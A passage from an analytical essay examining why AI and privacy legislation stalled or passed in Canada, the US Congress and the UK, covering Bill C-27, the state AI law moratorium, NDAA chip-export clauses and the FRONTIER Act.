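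Members sometimes blurred the distinction between separate votes and separate bills. Masse told the House in December 2024 that the Speaker had "ruled to separate the bills", when the Speaker had only separated the votes. To get two bills, the House would have had to pass a motion giving the committee the power to divide C-27, and members tried this at least three times.

In June 2023 the Conservatives proposed splitting C-27 into three bills, one for each act. Perkins argued that the bill's 120 pages affected every person and business in the country, and that members deserved to study and vote on each act separately. Yves Perron of the Bloc called the motion "a stunt to delay the agenda".

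On 30 November 2023, two days after Champagne sent the committee his new AIDA text, the Conservatives tried again. Rempel Garner ended her speech by moving to adjourn the debate. She later said she had wanted to bring the split to a vote, although adjourning a debate normally postpones the decision. The House took about 45 minutes to vote her motion down, and Lamoureux called it another filibuster.

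Masse made his own attempt on 10 December 2024, when he proposed a Bill C-27A with both privacy acts and a Bill C-27B with AIDA. The House debated the proposal from 1:15 p.m. until 2 p.m., when the time for that kind of business ended, and did not vote on it. Parliament was prorogued 27 days later.

### What held up the committee

Most of the delay during the committee's clause-by-clause review of C-27 came from the privacy half of the bill, particularly the proposed tribunal. If combining privacy law with AIDA stopped the bill, AIDA should have taken up most of the committee's time.

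The tribunal would have heard appeals under the new privacy act and imposed penalties. Perkins objected that only three of its six members would need any familiarity with privacy law. He compared the new tribunal to the Competition Tribunal, which decides cases brought by Canada's competition regulator. Masse made the same comparison and said the Competition Tribunal had made the regulator pay $10 million towards the legal costs of Rogers, a telecommunications company whose takeover of a rival the regulator had opposed. He feared that a tribunal of political appointees would similarly overrule the Privacy Commissioner.

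Samir Chhabra, an official in Champagne's department, argued the opposite. He told the committee that if a company could get "a fresh start" in court, it could attack how the commissioner had handled the case, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. A tribunal would have to defer to the commissioner's findings, which would make the commissioner "far more powerful". Members could disagree about this in good faith, and their disagreement did not depend on AIDA.

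By late May 2024 the dispute dominated the committee's meetings. "Tribunal" was the most distinctive word in the 22 May transcript, by openparliament.ca's count. When an opposition member tried to change an amendment on the subject, the Liberal Ryan Turnbull said he wouldn't let the change go forward (openparliament.ca).

At the committee's last meeting on the bill, on 26 September, Turnbull said the work had been productive until members got to the tribunal, where they had "reached an impasse". Masse also called the tribunal "the major blocking point", but he thought the government side had been delaying, while Turnbull insisted that long questioning of officials was not a filibuster. Members also discussed a complaint about Champagne, who had told reporters that the opposition had been slowing the bill for over a year. They agreed that the chair would write to ask him to be more careful,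 according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*. In December Masse said the committee was still waiting for the amendments Champagne had promised.

AIDA did take up some of the committee's time at the hearings. Eleven of the 21 meetings with witnesses took place after Champagne sent the text of his AIDA amendments. If all eleven were about AI and a privacy-only bill could have skipped them, clause-by-clause review might have started about eleven weeks earlier. But the tribunal dispute went unresolved from late May 2024 until prorogation, more than seven months later, so another eleven weeks would probably not have settled it. The best counterargument is that an earlier start would have forced a decision on the dispute before the autumn of 2024, when relations between the parties were much worse. That is plausible, but it makes AIDA a contributing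 cause at most.

The 2020 privacy bill is weak evidence for the same conclusion. It proposed a tribunal but no AI rules, and it lapsed before reaching a committee.

Bundling more obviously harmed AIDA, which had to wait behind the privacy acts. On 26 September Masse doubted that the committee would ever get to "the AI stuff", and he thought that even if it did, there was probably not enough time left for the bill to pass the Senate. So the critics had a point about bundling, though they usually described the AI rules delaying the privacy acts rather than the privacy acts delaying the AI rules.

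Either proposal for splitting C-27 would have let members put AIDA aside, but would not have settled whether Canada needed a privacy tribunal. Masse's version would have kept the tribunal in the privacy bill, where the dispute was. The Conservatives' three-way version would have given the tribunal its own bill, but the committee got stuck on an amendment to the privacy act, which also contained provisions on the tribunal's powers.

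A rival explanation is that AIDA failed because it was a bad bill. Attard-Frost blames its unclear requirements, the limited public participation in drafting it, and a government that did not take enough responsibility for these errors. If that is right, AIDA would have been in trouble even as a separate bill. The government's stand-alone privacy bill of 2026 is a more direct test of the claim that adding AI rules sank the privacy reforms.

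### The plan to split the online harms bill

Bill C-63 also drew this criticism. In May 2025 OpenMedia and 13 other organisations and experts cited both bills as examples when they asked the government to stop packing digital policy into omnibus bills, according to Scoop's *Civil Society Calls For Overhaul Of Canada's Approach To Digital Policy* (2025). The Liberals had agreed on 4 December 2024 to split C-63, six days before Lamoureux argued against splitting C-27.

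The government introduced C-63 in February 2024. The bill would have created a regulator to make social media companies reduce the risks to their users, especially children. It also contained much more controversial measures against hatred, which would have changed the Criminal Code and the Canadian Human Rights Act. Two days after the bill appeared, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called for those measures to be removed. Geist (2024) wrote that by the autumn it was hard to find anyone who supported the bill as it stood.

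Justice minister Arif Virani planned to split Bill C-63 in two, with the online safety rules and a duty on internet services to report child sexual abuse material in one package and the hate provisions in the other. The first package would get priority, and the justice committee would start studying it at once, according to OpenMedia's *Now Online Harms Bill C-63 can be a win for Canada* (2024). Virani said he was splitting the bill because time was short. The House had debated it on only one day since September, because the privilege debate over the green technology fund had blocked most legislation. He hoped to find measures that members could "agree to immediately", as Global News' *Online harms bill to be split between child protections, hate speech* (2024) reported.

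The Canadian Civil Liberties Association welcomed the plan and Geist called it "long overdue", but the Conservatives were not persuaded. Their justice critic told Virani to drop the new regulator and adopt a Conservative bill instead, and Rempel Garner rejected even the narrower version in *Climb-down for Liberals on draconian Bill C-63 proposed by Conservatives*. Virani still wanted both halves to pass eventually, according to *Justice Minister urges opposition to pass online harms protection for children*, a report from CPAC, Canada's parliamentary television channel.

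Prorogation came 33 days after the announcement and ended C-63. The plan to split the bill is a poor test of whether smaller bills do better, because almost nothing was moving through the House by then. A cybersecurity bill, C-26, lapsed the same day even though it had got further than the other two and all parties accepted the need for it, according to Fasken. The plan won over some of C-63's critics outside Parliament, but it could not create floor time, and the main opposition party objected to the half that was expected to pass easily. If Virani had split the bill in February, when Geist first criticised the hate provisions, the result would be better evidence.

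### Privacy bills in the US Congress

The US Congress is a closer comparison because it has considered similar privacy bills with and without AI clauses. These clauses were much smaller than AIDA. They were sections of a privacy bill rather than a separate act, and dealt with algorithms that process personal data.

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 would have required large holders of data to assess the potential harms of their algorithms, describe what they were doing to reduce them, and send these assessments to the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency. The bill would also have banned most organisations from using personal data in ways that discriminate by race, gender or other protected characteristics. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's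 *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). In the same session, the committee added a two-year deadline for the assessments and more detail on what they had to contain (National Law Review).

The algorithm clauses seem to have helped the bill. On 25 August, 48 civil rights, privacy and consumer groups urged Speaker Nancy Pelosi to bring it to a vote, partly because of its rules on discrimination and algorithms, according to EPIC's *Move H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022).

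The obstacle was preemption, meaning that the federal law would have displaced state laws on the same subject. California Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Díaz Barragán cast the only two committee votes against the bill (Hendrix, 2022). California already had its own privacy law, and its officials lobbied Pelosi, who also represented the state. Only she could decide whether the House voted on the bill, according to Duball's *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act*. Shortly before the House returned in September, she said California must be able to keep enforcing its stronger protections. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California's tougher protections* (2022) called her statement "a potential death knell".

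The bill never got a floor vote, although it would probably have passed, according to Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had separate objections, mainly to how the bill would be enforced. The complaint about algorithms in California's campaign was that the bill did too little. One group objected that it would not let people opt out of automated decisions, a right that California's law required regulators to develop.

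Two years later the same committee tried again with the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), but its leaders took the AI clauses out. In May 2024 a subcommittee approved a draft that still contained them. The 20 June version dropped the section on civil rights and algorithms, along with a right to opt out when companies use algorithms for consequential decisions, according to Akin's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024). Members introduced the bill on 25 June, and the full committee was due to mark it up on the 27th (Hunton Andrews Kurth's *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates* (2024)). Five minutes before the meeting, a Republican aide announced that it was cancelled.

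The deletion had moved the text towards Republican positions, and the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, had accepted it, but it did not win over the Republican leadership. On the eve of the markup, Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise met the committee's Republicans without their chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, and Scalise explained his objections to the bill. According to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association whose reporter was at the meeting, many Republicans also disliked the bill's private right of action, which would have let individuals sue companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) used the cancellation to ask for changes on lawsuits and preemption. Those disputes predated the algorithm clauses, and deleting the clauses did not resolve them.

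The deletion also turned former supporters against the bill. More than 50 groups asked the committee to postpone the markup and restore the civil rights section, and said that otherwise the bill "should not advance" (The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership*, 2024). The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which had helped argue for the 2022 bill over California's law, was one of the groups leading the letter.

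The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders* (2024) credits these groups in its title with stopping the markup. But the IAPP and Akin both point to Republican opposition, which is the likelier cause, since Republicans controlled the committee and the House. That opposition might have been even stronger with the AI clauses still in the bill. But removing them did not get the bill through committee, and the 2022 bill had cleared the same committee with such clauses by 51 votes.

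Republicans on the committee released another privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. It differs greatly from the earlier bipartisan bills (Kerry 2026) and would override almost every state privacy law (StateScoop 2026). It would still let people opt out of the use of their data in automated decisions (CyberScoop). Members split along party lines over the bill at a subcommittee hearing on 3 June (StateScoop 2026).

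## The view that AI clauses pass best inside bills that must pass

Many members of Congress, by contrast, think bundling helps proposals pass. If a proposal can't get floor time or 60 Senate votes by itself, they try to attach it to a must-pass bill. Anyone who objects then has to oppose the whole bill to stop one clause.

The usual choice is the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has enacted for 65 fiscal years in a row, according to Legis1, a site that follows legislation. The *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief* from ICAS, a Washington think tank on US-China relations, reports that the defence act put long-term measures against China into law in December 2025, even though many separate bills on China had stalled at an early stage.

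### An AI law inside a defence bill

The best example of success is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, authorised money for research institutes, and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The senior Democrat and Republican on the House science committee introduced it as a separate bill in March 2020. The House never voted on that bill, but added its text to the defence bill in July, and House and Senate negotiators kept it in the final version.

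President Trump vetoed that defence bill for reasons unrelated to AI. He wanted Congress to repeal online platforms' legal protection for what their users post, and he objected to renaming military bases that honoured Confederate officers. Both chambers overrode the veto, and the AI act became law on 1 January 2021.

A must-pass bill can give a proposal floor time and even get it past a veto. But this act placed no duties on companies and faced little opposition, so it might well have passed on its own in a less busy year.

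### The moratorium on state AI laws

A plan to block state AI laws was a much harder test of this view. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and technology companies complained that they could face fifty sets of rules. In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed a ten-year moratorium that would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with limited exceptions. The proposal contained no federal rules to replace those laws.

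As a separate bill, the moratorium would almost certainly have failed in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats and needed 60 votes to end debate. They instead put it in the budget bill containing Trump's tax cuts, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", which they planned to pass through a procedure called reconciliation.

Reconciliation is a process for bringing taxes and spending into line with a budget plan. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution instructing particular committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by set amounts. The committees write those changes, and the budget committees usually combine them into one bill. By law, the Senate can debate that bill for only 20 hours, so opponents can't filibuster it and a simple majority can pass it.

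A majority could abuse this procedure by putting all its policies in a budget bill. The Byrd rule, adopted in the 1980s and named after Senator Robert Byrd, is meant to prevent that. Any senator can object that a provision is "extraneous", for example because it changes neither spending nor revenue, or its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its effect on policy. The Senate's parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises on whether the objection is valid. If the presiding officer upholds it, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill continues, unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule.

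The House has no such rule. On 22 May it passed the budget bill with the moratorium in it by 215 votes to 214, without a separate floor vote on that clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican whose opposition could have defeated the bill, said in June that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

In the Senate, a plain ban on enforcing state AI laws would probably have failed the Byrd rule, because it would hardly have affected the federal budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to broadband money. Congress had created a fund of about $42 billion in 2021 to extend internet access, and Cruz's text added $500 million, which states could also spend on AI infrastructure. A state could receive the new money only if it stopped enforcing its AI laws, and the parliamentarian accepted this as a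 condition on federal spending. Critics feared that a state that refused could also lose its share of the original fund, and Cruz revised the text again after the parliamentarian raised the issue.

The rewrite made the moratorium much weaker. The House version would have bound every state, but Cruz's let a state keep its laws by turning down the money. Divided equally, $500 million comes to $10 million a state, which a large state with several AI laws could easily have given up.

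State attorneys general objected to the moratorium, as did more than 260 state legislators, who called it "reckless", according to Quinlan. Seventeen Republican governors also asked Senate leaders to remove it.

Cruz then looked for a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June they agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, image or voice. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child safety groups and others objected that companies could use this condition to attack the laws the compromise was supposed to protect. Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June.

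By then the Senate was in its "vote-a-rama", when debate time on a reconciliation bill has run out but senators can still propose amendments, which the Senate votes on one after another. Leaders can't easily prevent a vote on striking a clause. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, proposed striking the moratorium. With 47 votes from the Democratic side, they needed only four Republicans.

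Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than voted to remove it, because Cruz and other supporters of preemption voted for removal once it was clear that they had lost. The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day on the vice-president's tie-breaking vote.

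The two chambers had therefore reached opposite results on much the same proposal, in the same bill, within 40 days. Opponents had more time to organise before the Senate vote, which probably explains part of the difference. But the separate vote also mattered a great deal, because senators could vote to remove the moratorium and still vote for the president's tax cuts, while House Republicans who disliked it had to either accept it or defeat the tax cuts. Reconciliation protected the moratorium from a filibuster, but it also gave opponents a vote on removing it that leaders could not block.

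### Two clauses left out of the 2025 defence bill

The defence bill works almost the other way round. It normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, but senior members of both parties and chambers usually negotiate the final text in private. Each chamber then votes on the whole text with little or no chance to amend it, so a clause that gets into the final version is fairly safe.

Supporters of preemption tried this route in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said on 17 November that Republican leaders were considering adding a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the defence bill (the NDAA). Trump backed the idea the next day and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill", as Quinlan reported. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the proposal "a poison pill", meaning a clause that could cause the whole bill to fail.

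Schatz's objection mattered more than it would have in the summer, because Republicans needed some Democratic votes for the defence bill and had needed none for the budget bill. Many Republicans also disliked preemption, and neither the Speaker nor the Senate majority leader had argued for it prominently by mid-November, according to Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, an advocacy group. In early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill would not include preemption and said leaders would look for another place for it.

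The negotiators also left out the GAIN AI Act, a clause that had got much further. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had first introduced it as a separate bill. It would have required American chipmakers to fill all outstanding American orders before exporting advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries, and would have barred them from offering foreign buyers a better price. The Senate passed it in October in a package of amendments that the defence bill's managers considered noncontroversial, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

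Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed the act. The company argued that it would restrict competition abroad and was unnecessary, since Nvidia would not deprive American customers of chips, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, came to Washington on 3 December, the same day that Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had kept the act out of the final text. The White House had reportedly opposed the act after Nvidia's protests, according to The Star's *US Congress unveils bill with curbs on China tech investment* (2025).

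Negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill, so it failed without any senator having to vote against it. The Senate passed the bill 77 to 20, and Trump signed it the next day, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025). The bill did include the FIGHT China Act, which restricts American investment in Chinese technology, including AI. So the negotiators were willing to use the defence bill against China's technology industry, but that year they would not do so over the objections of Nvidia and the White House.

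### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, a week before he signed the defence act, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws rather than wait for Congress to find another bill for preemption. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and funding. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose access to some of the remaining money in the broadband fund.

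This last threat resembled the condition Cruz had written in June, except that it applied to money from the older fund. Trump thus revived by executive order an idea that the Senate had just removed from a bill. The order could not give companies the certainty of a federal law, because courts would have to decide whether each challenge or condition was legal. Trump also asked his advisers in the order to draft a law overriding conflicting state rules, and House members proposed preemption again in draft bills in 2026.

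Parts of the GAIN AI Act came back in a similar way. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, states that the administration adopted the act's core principles in a January 2026 rule on exports of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip. Banks has an interest in presenting his defeated bill as a success, but he also wanted to put the rule into statute so that it would be harder to reverse.

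### Chip controls in the current defence bill

In 2026 Banks and other members of both parties tried to put three chip bills into the defence bill for fiscal year 2027:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as advanced, to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months. Before licensing exports of weaker AI chips to those countries, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the sales would not reduce American supply.
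- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced AI chips abroad, to make smuggling harder.
- The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, including those made by ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

All three had support as separate bills. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the first, which would ban Blackwell sales for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). By July, the committee had advanced versions of all three. That month, senior senators put them in the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill. They also cut the Blackwell ban to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news article reposted by Senator Jim Banks' office.

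The defence bill itself stalled on 14 July, when the Senate voted 50 to 46 to end debate on whether to take it up, ten votes short of the three-fifths needed, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to the war with Iran. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois said she would vote no unless the bill barred spending on the war, according to Breaking Defense's *Senate Democrats block NDAA amid concerns on Iran war budget topline* (2026). The dispute about the war delayed the chip measures, which were popular in both parties, much as the privacy tribunal had delayed AIDA.

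In the House, an addition nearly stopped the defence bill. Republican leaders planned to attach the SAVE America Act, a bill on voter eligibility. On 30 June the House rejected the terms of debate by 224 votes to 198, after 13 Republicans complained that leaders had not tied the voter identification rules to the defence bill firmly enough, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The House accepted new terms by three votes on 21 July and passed the bill the next day by 216 to 212. The Armed Services Committee had approved it by 44 to 12 in June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The elections measure may not explain all of the lost support, but it shows that members can put a must-pass bill at risk by adding too much to it.

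The House version seems not to have included the three chip bills. In late August, three conservative groups wrote to House leaders demanding that they accept the measures from the Senate's version, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026). But in November Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, called for a defence bill without additions that would harm the American chip industry, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

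By early December the chip measures looked likely to get into the final text. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include them and that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Politico's account, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), is more cautious, describing Scott's support as a "significant endorsement" of measures that committee members wanted in the bill. Negotiators were expected to release the text within days, and each chamber would still have to pass it.

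The proposals have changed since 2025, and so has Nvidia's position. Faisal writes that negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing a complete ban. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling licensed H200 chips there, so it has less to lose than it did a year ago. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Banks reminded Huang of Nvidia's lobbying against the GAIN AI Act and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" If the measures pass, it may be partly because their strongest opponent stopped fighting them, and less because of the defence bill.

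If this Congress ends before the defence bill becomes law, the chip measures will lapse. They would have supporters in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

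### Copyright and Britain's data bill

British peers tried a similar tactic in 2025 with the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government bill on subjects such as digital identity and the sharing of customer data. It originally contained no rules on AI and copyright, but ministers were consulting separately on whether to let AI developers train their models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The proposal infuriated many musicians, writers and film-makers, and the bill gave their allies in the House of Lords a chance to legislate before the government did.

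Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, led the effort. In January 2025 peers voted 145 to 126 for her amendments, which would have made AI developers follow British copyright law and disclose what material they had collected. The government used its Commons majority to remove them. On 12 May peers adopted a new transparency amendment by 272 votes to 125, and they passed further versions on 19 May, 2 June and 4 June, but the Commons rejected every one.

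Peers had some power because the bill started in the Lords, and the Commons cannot use the Parliament Act to override them on such bills. If both Houses had kept insisting on their positions, the bill would have fallen. Most peers did not want to lose a whole data law over one clause, so they changed the wording each time, which kept the argument going without causing the bill to fall.

The government could therefore wait, and it also had a procedural way to block the May amendment. The Commons rejected the amendment on the ground of "financial privilege", its right to decide on public spending, because enforcing the new duties would cost money. By convention, the Lords do not insist on an amendment rejected on this ground, but they can propose a different one. Peers gave way on 11 June, and the bill received royal assent eight days later.

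Peers did not get the duty on AI companies that they had voted for five times, but the act does require the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyrighted works in AI development, both within nine months. They probably would not have won even that without the data bill, since a backbencher would have struggled to get time in the Commons for a separate bill.

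### When a larger bill protects a clause

A larger bill protects a clause best when opponents can't remove it without defeating the rest. In May 2025, House Republicans had to accept the moratorium or vote down the whole bill. Procedures in the Senate and the House of Commons let members remove the AI clause and keep everything else. In that situation, supporters can protect the clause only by credibly threatening to defeat the whole bill. The peers who backed Kidron were not prepared to do that, and Cruz was never likely to sacrifice the tax cuts for a moratorium.

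Private negotiations over a defence bill avoid the risk of a hostile floor vote, but they also let a few negotiators drop a clause without a vote. The GAIN AI Act was dropped even though it had already passed the Senate. A sponsor who chooses the defence bill therefore needs fewer allies, but those allies must include nearly everyone who controls the final text, and often the White House.

This makes must-pass bills most useful for proposals that have broad support but no floor time, such as the research act of 2020. There is much weaker evidence that they can help a proposal with powerful opponents to pass. They can also make an unpopular proposal harder to defend, because opponents can attack how it got into the bill as well as what it would do. Walter made this complaint in November 2025, when he told Quinlan that trying preemption again after the summer's outcry was "more galling" and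 had nothing to do with defence.

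## The view that committee chairs and floor leaders decide

A committee chair or party leader can kill an ordinary bill without a recorded vote by not scheduling it, so sponsors look for must-pass bills to attach theirs to. People who blame these gatekeepers think most AI bills in Congress die this way. In their view, the support of three or four key members matters more than the total number of supporters.

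AI bills are especially exposed to the decisions of committee chairs because they cut across the subjects of several committees. When a House bill goes to more than one committee, the Speaker names a primary one. The others can insist on their turn or waive it, often in exchange for a letter acknowledging their jurisdiction, so each chair has something to bargain with. According to Faisal's *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, committee leaders compete for credit and control over AI, and this can hold up a bill before it gets a hearing.

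A determined majority can get around a committee chair or floor leader. In the House, 218 members can sign a discharge petition to force a vote on a bill that a committee has held for at least 30 legislative days. Members of the majority party seldom sign, because doing so publicly defies their own leaders. But in November 2025 a petition for a bill to release the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein reached 218 signatures against the Speaker's wishes, and the House then passed the bill by 427 votes to 1.

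Senate committees are easier to avoid. A senator can use the chamber's rules to put a new bill on the calendar without sending it to a committee. The bill then needs floor time, which the majority leader controls, so the leader usually has more say than any committee chair over whether it advances.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The fullest example from 2026 is a House proposal that its sponsors rewrote twice in six months. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act to get comments before introducing it as a bill. Two more members from each party joined them.

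The draft's main duties fell on large developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year would have had to publish a plan for handling "catastrophic risk". The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan had to explain how the company protected its unreleased models from theft and what it would do after a serious safety incident. It also had to cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model would get around human oversight. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

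In return, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use or deploy AI. This preemption was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium of 2025 and came with federal rules, but it would have displaced a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would help enforce the new federal standards.

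Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. Another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but did not think the federal rules were strong enough to justify overriding the states.

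Members of Trahan's own party also objected to the draft. On the day she released it, the House Democrats' commission on AI said it could not support the text, which "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the draft's preemption clause. Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, said the commission spoke only for itself, not for the party's leadership.

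Republican leaders were unenthusiastic for a different reason. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), House Majority Leader Steve Scalise supported preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chair, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. So within a week of the draft's publication, it was clear that it would need Guthrie's approval.

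Another problem was that the draft was itself a bundle. It covered the effects of AI on jobs as well as model safety, and would have extended a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information through fiscal year 2035. Congress had been unable to agree on a long renewal of that law, partly because of objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. Anyone with those objections had a reason to oppose the AI draft too.

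On 23 July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a smaller, stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It kept the rules for frontier developers, whose duties, such as independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, increased with company size. It had five original cosponsors. Its sponsors still promised uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), so the narrower bill also faced the argument about preemption.

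According to Faisal, the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said in September that the FRONTIER Act would no longer advance. Faisal does not give the chair's reason. If the June draft had failed mainly because it covered too much, the July bill should have done better, but it didn't.

Lack of committee time is not a convincing explanation either. Guthrie's committee approved five telecommunications bills on 16 September, according to Neenan's *House Commerce Committee Clears Five Telecom Bills* (2026), and some of its priorities became law after the election. On 3 December President Trump signed a bipartisan act to speed up permits for pipelines and other energy projects, which Guthrie said Republicans on the committee had worked "tirelessly" to achieve (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform*, 2026). Telecommunications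 bills are usually easier to agree on than AI bills, and the permitting law took most of a Congress to negotiate. But Guthrie had some room to choose his committee's work, and he didn't choose the FRONTIER Act.

Obernolte and Trahan released a revised outline in the autumn. It would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue would have to submit to outside evaluations, and the office could order them to correct serious risks. The June draft had set its threshold for large developers at $500 million, though the duties it imposed on them were different. By 27 November neither this outline nor another bipartisan one, the SAFE AI Act, had reached a floor vote. With so little of this Congress left, both are probably better understood as drafts for the next one.

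### Eleven House bills without a floor vote

By 17 September, House committees had cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). These bills are better evidence of gatekeeping than the FRONTIER Act because each already had committee approval, which left Speaker Mike Johnson and the other Republican leaders to decide whether to hold a floor vote.

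Johnson had signalled that the House would take no action on AI before it left for a six-week recess that ran past the election. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Pressure to act was unusually high because several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just gone public with fears that their own products could threaten human survival. Members responded with several new bipartisan efforts, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The House then left early, as McDaniel reported for NPR in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026).

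Leaders did find time that week for a bill about the electricity that data centres use. St. George's *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (2026) reported that the House was preparing to vote on it while no vote on AI regulation was in sight, and the House passed it on 16 September. The bill would require state utility regulators to consider, but not necessarily adopt, a standard under which data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called the measure "relatively toothless". Johnson evidently objected to regulating AI developers, but not to everything connected with AI.

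The count of 11 is still limited evidence, because the House spends most of August away and a bill that cleared committee in July had only a few working weeks before the recess. Many ordinary bills also wait months for the floor. But leaders scheduled none of the 11, and the Speaker had said in advance that he would not, which makes normal delay a weaker explanation. If they had scheduled even two or three, normal delay might have explained the rest.

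### Talks and objections in the Senate

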